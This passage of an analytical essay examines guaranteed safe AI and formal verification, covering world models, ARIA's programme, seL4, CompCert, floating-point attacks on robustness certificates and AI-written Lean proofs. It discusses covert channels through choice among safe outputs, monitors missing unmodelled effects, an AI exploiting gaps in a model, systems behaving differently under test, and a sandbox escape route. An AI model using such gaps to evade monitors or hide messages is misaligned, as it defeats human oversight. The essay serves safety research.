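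Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is less dismissive. He likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue a range of approaches, but he thinks many papers substantially overclaim. Some of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* support him. In one, an AI designs geoengineering schemes "which verifiably stabilise the climate system" without harming ecosystems, but the paper describes the world model in only one line, as a model of complex climate dynamics.

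Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI in terms of proofs about a model of the world, so nobody disputes that the proofs are about a model. The disagreement is about whether people can make that model good enough.

### Leaving the uncertain parts open

Defenders mainly answer that a model can be true without being precise. A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. The tank equation is a sound overapproximation if its assumptions hold. It predicts a range two degrees wide for the next temperature, and the proof works as long as the real temperature falls within that range.

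This also answers much of the objection about initial conditions. If the thermometer may be off by 2 degrees, the verifier can treat a reading of 45 as anything from 43 to 47. The AI then has to aim for 47.2°C instead of 49, and the proof holds without anyone knowing the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that some initial conditions are harder to handle. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't provide.

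Dickson also complains that advocates promise failure rates of zero, when rough estimates would be more reasonable. The reply is that some guarantees fall between the two. A verifier might prove that the tank has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, or run a calculation that would reach a correct bound on that chance if it ran long enough. The second guarantee is weak because the bound can be wrong whenever someone stops the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, and convergence alone only reaches Level 6 or 7.

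The defenders cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation as evidence that simple models can be enough. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The defenders acknowledge that this model has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that simple models are useful, but the argument depends on their being sound.

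People are harder to model than rubber. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This keeps the model sound but can make the proof harder to obtain.

Suppose workers sometimes top up the tank with hot solvent, which raises its temperature by up to 4 degrees. They do this about once a day. If the model leaves out top-ups, it is unsound, and a tank that the AI is holding at 49°C can reach 54. The engineers therefore widen the model:

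| Top-ups that the model allows | Temperature the AI can aim for |
|---|---|
| None | 49°C |
| At most one an hour | 45°C |
| One in any minute | None |

In the last row, the model assumes nothing about the workers' behaviour, so it has to allow for a top-up every minute. The modelled tank could then climb towards 70°C even with the heater off, so the verifier can't certify any way of running the heater. It can't even certify never switching the heater on, although the real tank would be in no danger if the heater stayed off.

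The middle row works well and gives up only four degrees. But it assumes something about how often workers top up the tank, and their behaviour was left open to avoid assumptions of that kind. Engineers could put a timed lock on the valve, so that the assumption would be about the lock, which is much easier to test than the workers' behaviour. Adding the lock also changes the factory, and the method may often need such changes before it can prove anything useful.

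A biological example in the reply has a similar drawback. Dickson had argued that judging whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. The defenders answer that a virus can't infect anyone unless one of its proteins helps it enter a human cell. A verifier could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of membrane. This overapproximation requires far less computation than simulating a body. The defenders concede that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. They propose stockpiling antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and forbidding only the sequences for which no antibody works, but they consider this too hard for current technology. The test also covers only infection, while the 2024 proposal would also block DNA for making toxic chemicals.

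Engineers can sometimes measure how much useful output is lost to caution. *GridAnchor* (2026) tested ways of stopping AI agents from taking harmful actions on a power grid, over 16 test days. Without protection, the agents took about 38 actions per run based on false information. A safety filter prevented every voltage violation but held back 50 megawatt-hours of electricity. The paper's own method, which looks for the faulty agent, also prevented every violation and held back less. Neither method came with a formal proof, but the comparison suggests that better information about what has gone wrong can make some of the caution unnecessary.

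### Backups, monitors and short horizons

The defenders can handle even the tank whose workers may do anything by adding a simple backup controller. In this design, called a black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller never takes the system to a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. Suppose the tank has a chiller that removes 5 degrees a minute. At 50°C, with the heater off and a top-up under way, the tank would be at most 52 − 5 = 47°C a minute later. The AI can then aim for 45°C again, and the model can still allow a top-up every minute.

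The proof now depends on the chiller working, which engineers can test without knowing anything about the AI. This is one of the better exchanges available, but it requires a chiller or an equivalent in other systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that for a moving car, the equivalent can't be an off switch. Overman and Bayati's penalty had the same difficulty with its harmless baseline action.

A backup can also help when the model is wrong. A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and switches control to the backup if they disagree. Suppose again that the model leaves out top-ups and the AI aims for 49°C. The first top-up can take the tank to 54°C, and the monitor reacts a minute too late. If the AI aims for 45°C, the same top-up leaves the tank at 50°C or below, the monitor detects the jump, and the chiller starts. So monitoring works if the first unmodeled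 event is small enough to survive and the sensors can detect it. This is a much weaker assumption than that the model is never wrong, though the designers have to leave a margin for an error they haven't identified.

Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. The reply accepts that this may be so and argues that short guarantees are still useful, since the operators can return the system to a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier approves the next one. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how confidence fades over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps should be safe with probability at least

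(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute, this comes to 99.86% for a day and 59% for a year. A new proof every morning doesn't raise the yearly figure, because 365 such days still come to 59%. Short horizons make proofs easier to find, but they make the system safer only if people use the breaks between them to correct the model.

The formula also needs a value for ε, which no proof provides. To support an ε of one in a million with 95% confidence, engineers would have to watch the tank for about three million minutes, or 5.7 years, without seeing the model fail. With 100 identical tanks, they would need three weeks. This is ordinary testing, but because it tests a tank rather than an AI, engineers don't have to worry that the subject will behave differently when it recognises a test.

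The tank may behave differently under a new controller, however. Suppose the engineers measured ε while a thermostat heated the tank gently. An AI that switches the heater on and off in short bursts might create a hot layer above the thermometer, where neither the verifier nor the monitor would detect it. If such bursts score well on the AI's task, the AI will tend to find them, just as best-of-N finds the one answer that a reward model overrates. The value of ε therefore has to hold for the actions the AI will choose. Partly for this reason, the defenders limit their claims to systems that can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone, but creating a hot layer in a tank requires no new physics.

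### The assumptions behind other strategies

The most general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Developers who rely on tests, for instance, assume that real use will resemble the tests. This reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects guaranteed safe AI merely because it makes assumptions.

But a world model makes explicit only what it includes. Somebody thought of draughts and mentioned them in the tank equation, but the equation also excludes top-ups without any mention of them. Likewise, an auditor could have read every line of a model of OpenAI's sandbox and missed the escape route through the package registry, unless they already knew what else a registry can do.

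Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that somebody could build sufficiently accurate world models by the time an AI can seriously endanger humanity, because such an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a safety proof needs different knowledge from a plan. To carry out a plan, the AI needs to know only one course of events that will work, whereas the verifier's model has to cover all the harmful ones. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on guaranteed safe AI, describes the same imbalance in computer security, where defenders must secure every entry point and an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses. An AI's knowledge may also be spread over billions of network weights that nobody can read, while a model that supports a safety proof should ideally be open to inspection.

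### Harm is harder to specify than temperature

A temperature limit is easy to write down, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice proves harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Measurable substitutes for harm can fail under optimisation, like any other proxy objective.

The defenders respond that a specification can list only the physical states to avoid in one setting, without trying to describe everything people value. A separate requirement can cover performance, so that an AI that leaves the heater off forever doesn't count as a success. They think the approach is a good fit for power grids and supply chains, but a poor one for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. This restriction is sensible and partly answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, but it also excludes some of the 2024 paper's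 own examples, such as a household robot that cleans, fetches things and ensures that no harm comes to anyone.

Even a complete specification usually leaves the AI a choice between several safe outputs, which a clever system might use to send a hidden message. If 1,024 heating schedules all pass the verifier, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits of information. The reply proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the solution is unique. For the tank, the rule could be to use the cheapest schedule that meets the specification, with a fixed way of breaking ties. The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 requests that could still add up to 1,000 bits, so the operators would have to limit the number of requests as well.

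### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director, set out in 2024 to build this architecture. One part was to create languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another was to spend £18 million on machine learning to develop AI that could use these tools. A third would apply the results in areas such as energy and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA funded nine research teams for this third part. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

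The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the selection would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of work on applications in physical systems, let the existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity.

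ARIA's reasons concern the pace of AI. The original plan assumed that the most dangerous systems might never become openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes that hypothesis as falsified. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. An earlier US military research programme showed that verified software can withstand determined attackers, and AI may make such proofs much cheaper to produce.

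None of this shows that Dickson was right, because a lack of good world models wasn't why ARIA shifted its focus away from physical systems. Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. But the programme now focuses on the area where Dickson's objections are weakest, so it will take longer to find out whether they hold elsewhere.

By late 2026 the programme had produced more theory and models than demonstrations. It had funded 22 theory projects to define the modelling languages, and at least seven of them had closed by September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models, and begun working with industrial partners on applications. ARIA had also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI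 agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. These projects are meant to test whether AI-written proofs can secure critical software at a useful speed and scale, and each runs in eight-week sprints, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA's overview of the programme reports no measured safety results for any AI system running behind a gatekeeper.

### Who writes the world model

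Frontier models have become very good at one of the three parts, producing the proof. AI systems can now write enormous formal proofs, such as the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, so finding a proof may soon be the easiest step. They are also strong programmers. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

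There is less evidence about world models and specifications. The reply cites WorldCoder, a research system, as a sign that AI is becoming able to write them, and predicts that AI assistants for mathematical modelling will develop much as programming assistants did. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work based on a similar forecast. Neither he nor the reply cites a measurement of how often AI-written world models omit something important.

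Such a measurement would be hard to make. When an AI writes a proof, a proof checker quickly accepts or rejects it, so the AI can learn from millions of attempts. But no program can tell whether the tank equation has left out the workers. A language model could still help a great deal by pointing out that someone might add hot solvent, and the defenders want to use AI to suggest edits and produce surprising counterexamples. They don't want it to write the world models alone, because a mistake or a deliberate omission would undermine every proof that relied on the model.

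As the proofs grow, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme is designing tools that help people audit them. The tank has only one equation to audit, but a national power grid would have a great many, most of them probably drafted by AI. Ammann also counts Dickson's question, whether a proof belongs to the machine in front of the customer, among the unsolved challenges. The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of this work without people having to trust them blindly, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. That dependence brings back a premise about learned components that the architecture had removed.

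## Failures outside the proof in verified software and neural networks

Guaranteed safe AI has hardly any working systems to judge it by, but it borrows a method that engineers have used for decades to prove programs correct. Some of those programs have been through years of use or deliberate attempts to break them. Researchers have recorded the bugs that turned up, so we can check which premises failed and what the proofs prevented.

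### A kernel and its list of assumptions

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4, a small kernel, always behaves as its specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 also stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

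The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The project has since removed the premise about the compiler on some processors, where an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including:

| Premise about | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
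| Boot code | About 1,200 lines start the kernel in a consistent state |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, so they don't affect its behaviour |
| Devices with direct access to memory | There are none, or they never overwrite the kernel |
| Leaks of information | The model includes every channel through which a secret could leak |

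The last premise is false, as the project acknowledges, because a program can learn secrets from how long operations take and the model omits timing. The theorem that secrets don't leak therefore applies only to the channels in the model.

By the seL4 project's own account, nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. Both kinds of code belong to the same kernel and project, so a difference in skill or care probably doesn't explain the result.

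### Random programs against a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a bug in it can break a program that was correct as written. CompCert is a C compiler whose main translation steps come with a machine-checked proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool generated random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

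CompCert had bugs too. In one test program, the comparison −1 <= (1 && x) should always have been true, because (1 && x) is always 0 or 1. The code CompCert generated evaluated it as false, as it would if it treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to C's implicit type conversions.

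Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field can't hold values below −32,768. The model set no limit because CompCert's design relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range offsets. The assembler did reject them, so the unproved assumption held in this case.

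Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs there. By early 2011, they had tested CompCert's development version for about six CPU-years without finding a program it translated wrongly. Their random programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so this is evidence about only part of C. But the same programs had exposed hundreds of bugs in compilers without a proof.

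### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

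| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With an incompatible library installed, incorrect programs passed verification |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
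| Verified protocols | 0 | |

All 16 bugs were at the boundary between verified components and everything else, and 11 of them were in the shim layer. The code at this boundary is typically a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs.

Some of the failed premises were explicit. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using the receiving server. Other premises were harder to notice. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use. One verified function correctly listed the entries a lagging server had missed, but it used some memory for each entry and crashed when a server fell more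 than 500,000 requests behind.

The bug in IronFleet's specification was different because the program itself worked correctly. It filtered out duplicate requests, so a payment that arrived twice would go through only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched the filter off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they set out to prove didn't require filtering duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues count it as a bug because applications that use such a system generally expect duplicates to be filtered.

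The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's sample programs, which was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. Because of a mistaken variable name, it checked only that the post wasn't empty. The program had already established that the post read "Uploaded", so this check could never fail.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and it may understate how common specification errors are. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang, which testers notice, whereas a missing requirement has no symptom until somebody relies on it.

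IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had proved that every message would fit into one network packet, while Verdi crashed on large messages. This suggests that more verification would have prevented many of the failures.

### What a robustness certificate states

People can write down what a kernel or a compiler should do, but nobody can do this for a network that recognises vases, so researchers prove a more limited property. Neural networks can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that the answer for one particular image will stay the same under any change smaller than a set size.

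Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, use a standard definition. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For an image x₀ and a bound ε, the certificate states that

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then label(x) = label(x₀)

With ε = 0.1, the network will give the same label even if each pixel's brightness changes independently by up to a tenth of the full range.

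A certified label can still be wrong. A detector that outputs "clear" for every picture would receive a certificate for each one at any ε, and the vase robot would then break every vase in its way. Developers therefore also need to count how many test images the network labels correctly. That count gives an average over the test images, so it doesn't guarantee a correct label for any particular new image. A certificate for one photograph also doesn't cover the next, so the robot would have to run the verifier on each new image.

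Issuing certificates is also hard. Many verifiers handle networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which units had a positive input, the network would reduce to a linear formula that a computer could check quickly. But with 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of which inputs are positive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that this kind of verification is NP-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems.

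The reason is that ReLU units can do logic. Let a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". "Not a" is simply 1 − a. More units can join many such clauses together and detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A network can therefore test whether a set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and change its label if it does. If x₀ is 0.5 everywhere and ε is 0.5, every possible input lies within the bound. Deciding whether any of them changes the label then means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied at all, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

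Many verifiers avoid the search by calculating a range for each unit. The range includes every value the unit can take, but it is often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, this method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Such a verifier can therefore fail to certify a network that satisfies the property, but in exact arithmetic it never certifies one that violates it.

### Certificates for a network nobody runs

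Computers don't use exact arithmetic. They round after nearly every operation, and a network performs millions of operations. Jia and Rinard showed how to turn these rounding errors into violations of a certificate:

1. They darkened a natural image until the verifier only just certified it. Because a network's output changes continuously, there is always an image with a margin as thin as one likes.
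2. They used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label.
3. They changed small patches of that altered image at random, by about 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept whatever made the network less confident, until the label changed.

The final image was inside the certified region, but the network gave it a different label. Jia and Rinard found such images for networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. They found them with several standard ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs.

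Jia and Rinard started from artificially dimmed images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found violations for unaltered test images. These attacks still look for certificates with almost no margin. For a network its owners trained themselves, requiring a margin larger than any possible rounding error would help, and Jia and Rinard want verifiers to account for rounding conservatively in this way.

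That is harder if the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. Szász and colleagues point out that the order of operations can change the result in computer arithmetic. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. Calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gives 1. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may use either order.

An attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 1 and the network behaves as certified. On a chip that adds in the other order, the sum is 0 and the network can swap its labels for most inputs. Szász and colleagues built networks that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way and misled every verifier they tested. A more precise verifier would not help, because the certificate is already correct for the network as a mathematical formula.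 However, the attacker must know a good deal about the machine that will run the network.

These verifiers relied on an incomplete description of the machine, as CompCert did with the PowerPC, but they had no assembler to catch the error. One remedy is to run networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Another is to verify the network as a particular machine will execute it, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. Researchers were still working on certificates for real arithmetic in 2026, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

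### When two images are the same

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate covers only small changes in pixel values, while people care about what a picture shows. Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the left changes some pixels at its edges from 0 to 1, ten times as much as ε = 0.1 allows. People would still read the same digit, but the certificate doesn't cover this change, or a slightly tilted camera or a shadow across the page.

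The certificate can also cover images that should have different labels. Suppose the top bar of a handwritten 7 is only 0.1 brighter than the background. Erasing the bar changes no pixel by more than 0.1 and leaves a 1. A network certified for the original image must give both images the same label, so it mislabels at least one of them.

No choice of ε solves this. A larger ε covers more of the changes that people ignore, but also more of the changes they care about. At ε = 0.5, every possible picture is within ε of a plain grey one, so a network certified for the grey picture would have to give all pictures the same label.

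Researchers use pixel distance as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" because they can define it formally. For the vase robot, a certificate would rule out a little camera noise changing the classification from "vase" to "clear". This is useful, but the robot's makers were mainly worried about jugs, reflections and bad light, most of which change the pixels by far more than ε.

### Proofs become cheap

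Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too much work for most projects. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Line counts somewhat overstate the AI's output, since one AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning. Even allowing for this, the time and labor needed for a machine-checked proof have fallen sharply.

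People have to read very little of a formal proof, even one as long as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, Lean's library of vetted mathematics. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. According to Sutherland, one proof checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

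Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the twenty-odd lines that people still had to read, which state the hypothesis and the related results in Alpöge's release. In two of the lines that the release added to Mathlib's, a single strict inequality excludes known exceptions, and a looser one would have made the statement false.

When proofs take little effort to produce, the programs that check them are tested first. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a programming error in the kernel. A week-old version of a second checker also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug. Joachim Breitner,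 who works on Lean, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit one unasked when told to prove a theorem, though some people had feared this might happen.

Claude then helped to repair the weakness by writing a new checker, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision and proving that con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on, as de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, Rust, and proved that it follows the same algorithm, so a compiler bug would have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

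AI wrote most of this verified software, and it works. Its specification was unusually convenient, because "never accept a proof of a false statement" is short and precise, and it covers nearly everything people want from a proof checker.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Other AI-written proofs have suited their purpose less well. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, examines a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 of these cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so any readers who assumed it did because they saw "checked in Lean" misled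 themselves.

The post also shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. In Lean, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Longer statements are harder to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these lines carefully. Checking them at 100 lines an hour would take an expert seven working days.

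A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying text is correct either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and finds that the two arguments don't correspond. An AI that translates a proof succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the translation changes the meaning. This may not matter much for a theorem, since the Lean proof is valid on its own. But if an AI translates a written safety requirement in the same way, people will believe they have a proof of the requirement they wrote, when they may have a proof of a different one.

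### Whether the specification is now the main cost

Ammann predicted that trust would concentrate in specifications and assumptions. This fits the mathematical cases well, where people only had to check the statements and definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but they expect that rushing to formalise everything will do lasting damage.

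In software, by contrast, most of the recorded bugs were outside the specification. The six front-end bugs in CompCert and most of the shim-layer bugs were in code that nobody had verified, often because verifying it would have taken a lot of work. If proofs become easy to produce, they can cover much of that code. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verified communication code would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs. seL4's developers believe that, in theory, proofs could remove every assumption on their list except those about the physical world.

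An AI can't prove anything about code that depends on its environment until somebody describes that environment. Verdi's programmers believed that a write to disk is always complete, even if the server crashes halfway through. If they had put that belief into a formal model, an AI could have produced a valid proof, and servers would still have failed after a crash. Even when proofs are easy to produce, somebody still has to specify what the program should do and how the machine, the network and the disk behave.

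It also makes some errors in both easier to find. An AI asked to disprove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would find the zeros immediately. Engineers can look for missing requirements as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet, by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether it still passes. In many proof systems, any change to a program also breaks its proof, so someone has to write a new proof to find out whether the specification allows the change. If AI wrote those proofs, engineers could try thousands of changes. They would still have to decide which of the changes that pass matter, and experts disagreed about that for IronFleet.

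A finished proof is sometimes evidence that its specification is correct. The Xena post argues that the best evidence for the 5,600 lines of group definitions is that the AI proved the theorem. If one of the definitions were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. Proving a safety property doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because leaving out a requirement makes the property weaker and so easier to prove. IronFleet passed verification with its duplicate filter switched off because nothing in the specification required the filter.

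The difficulty of writing a specification varies greatly with the subject. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state formally because mathematicians had long agreed on its meaning and Mathlib already contained the necessary definitions, among more than 100,000 others from over 700 contributors. Hardware and operating systems have manuals, which people can turn into formal models and test. Alignment has no comparable library for "manipulate", "harm" or even "looks like the same image", so an AI that proves theorems effortlessly would still have nothing adequate to prove about them.

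## Tests for whether a guarantee does real work

A valid proof can still give people no reason to trust a system, because nobody can check its premises or because those premises assume what the proof was supposed to establish. Six questions help tell such a guarantee from a useful one.

1. Can all the premises hold at once, and does the bound exclude anything? If not, the guarantee is vacuous. Nayebi's limit on failures over ten rounds, for example, excludes nothing unless the agent is almost free of error.
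2. Are the premises easier to believe than the safety claim, or do they restate it? A restatement leaves people as unsure as they were. Aligned-PAC is a borderline case, since it assumes that its sampled requirements represent what people want.
3. Can people check the premises before deployment without trusting the system? A capable AI may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Guaranteed safe AI does well here when its premises concern something like a chemical tank, which can't recognise a test.
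4. Does a small violation of a premise cause only a small failure? Premises about the real world are rarely exactly true. Prover-estimator debate deals with this by requiring stable arguments, in which a few wrong subclaims can't overturn the conclusion.
5. Do the premises survive the system's own optimisation? One that holds in ordinary situations may fail in the situations the system seeks out, as when best-of-N picks the one answer that a reward model overrates.
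6. Does the conclusion cover the harm people fear, or only an average rate? Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty limits the average loss, which a single catastrophe barely changes. Even a very low rate may not be reassuring, because rare failures add up at scale, as Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out. At one failure per million uses, a system that people use a billion times will fail about a thousand times.

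### Premises that restate the conclusion

Cryptographers have argued about such questions for decades, because nearly every proof that a cryptographic scheme is secure assumes that some computation is hard. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) illustrates the problem with a conversation. Alice has designed a new signature scheme, a method for signing digital messages. Bob asks what its security depends on, and she answers that it depends on the assumption that an attacker who has seen many signed messages can't produce a valid signature for a new one. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure.

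Strictly speaking, premises that together imply safety can't be weaker than safety. If A implies S, then S is true whenever A is, so

P(S) ≥ P(A)

A guarantee helps only if people can be more confident that all its premises hold than they were, before seeing the proof, that the system was safe. Suppose engineers initially think a robot has a 50% chance of being safe. A theorem then derives its safety from ten premises, each of which they consider 99% likely. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 10%, so they should be at least 90% confident that the robot is safe. If they consider each premise only 95% likely, that lower bound falls to 50%, which is no higher than their initial estimate.

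In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) were concerned about a sharp increase in new assumptions. Their guiding principle is that an assumption should be independent of the scheme whose security it supports. Alice's assumption fails this test because it mentions her own signatures. The assumption that it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product passes, because mathematicians can study it without reference to her scheme.

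The assumption that an equation describes a heated tank is independent of the AI that will control the heater. The assumption that an agent's deference score is accurate in every situation the agent will reach is less independent, because the situations it reaches depend on the agent.

### Grading assumptions by how easy they are to refute

Naor proposes grading assumptions by how hard it would be to refute them if they were false. A designer publishes a challenge that should be solvable only if the assumption is false. The grade depends mainly on how much work it takes to set the challenge and check an answer.

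| Grade | What a refutation requires | Naor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short challenge and a quick check, even if the weakness is rare | Factoring the product of two random primes is hard |
| Falsifiable | A challenge and a check that may grow in proportion to the weakness's rarity | Undoing RSA encryption is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The judge may have to run the attacker's own program | A variant of RSA in which the attacker can first request any number of examples |
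| None of these | Nobody has a clear way to tell whether the attacker has won | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the secret behind it |

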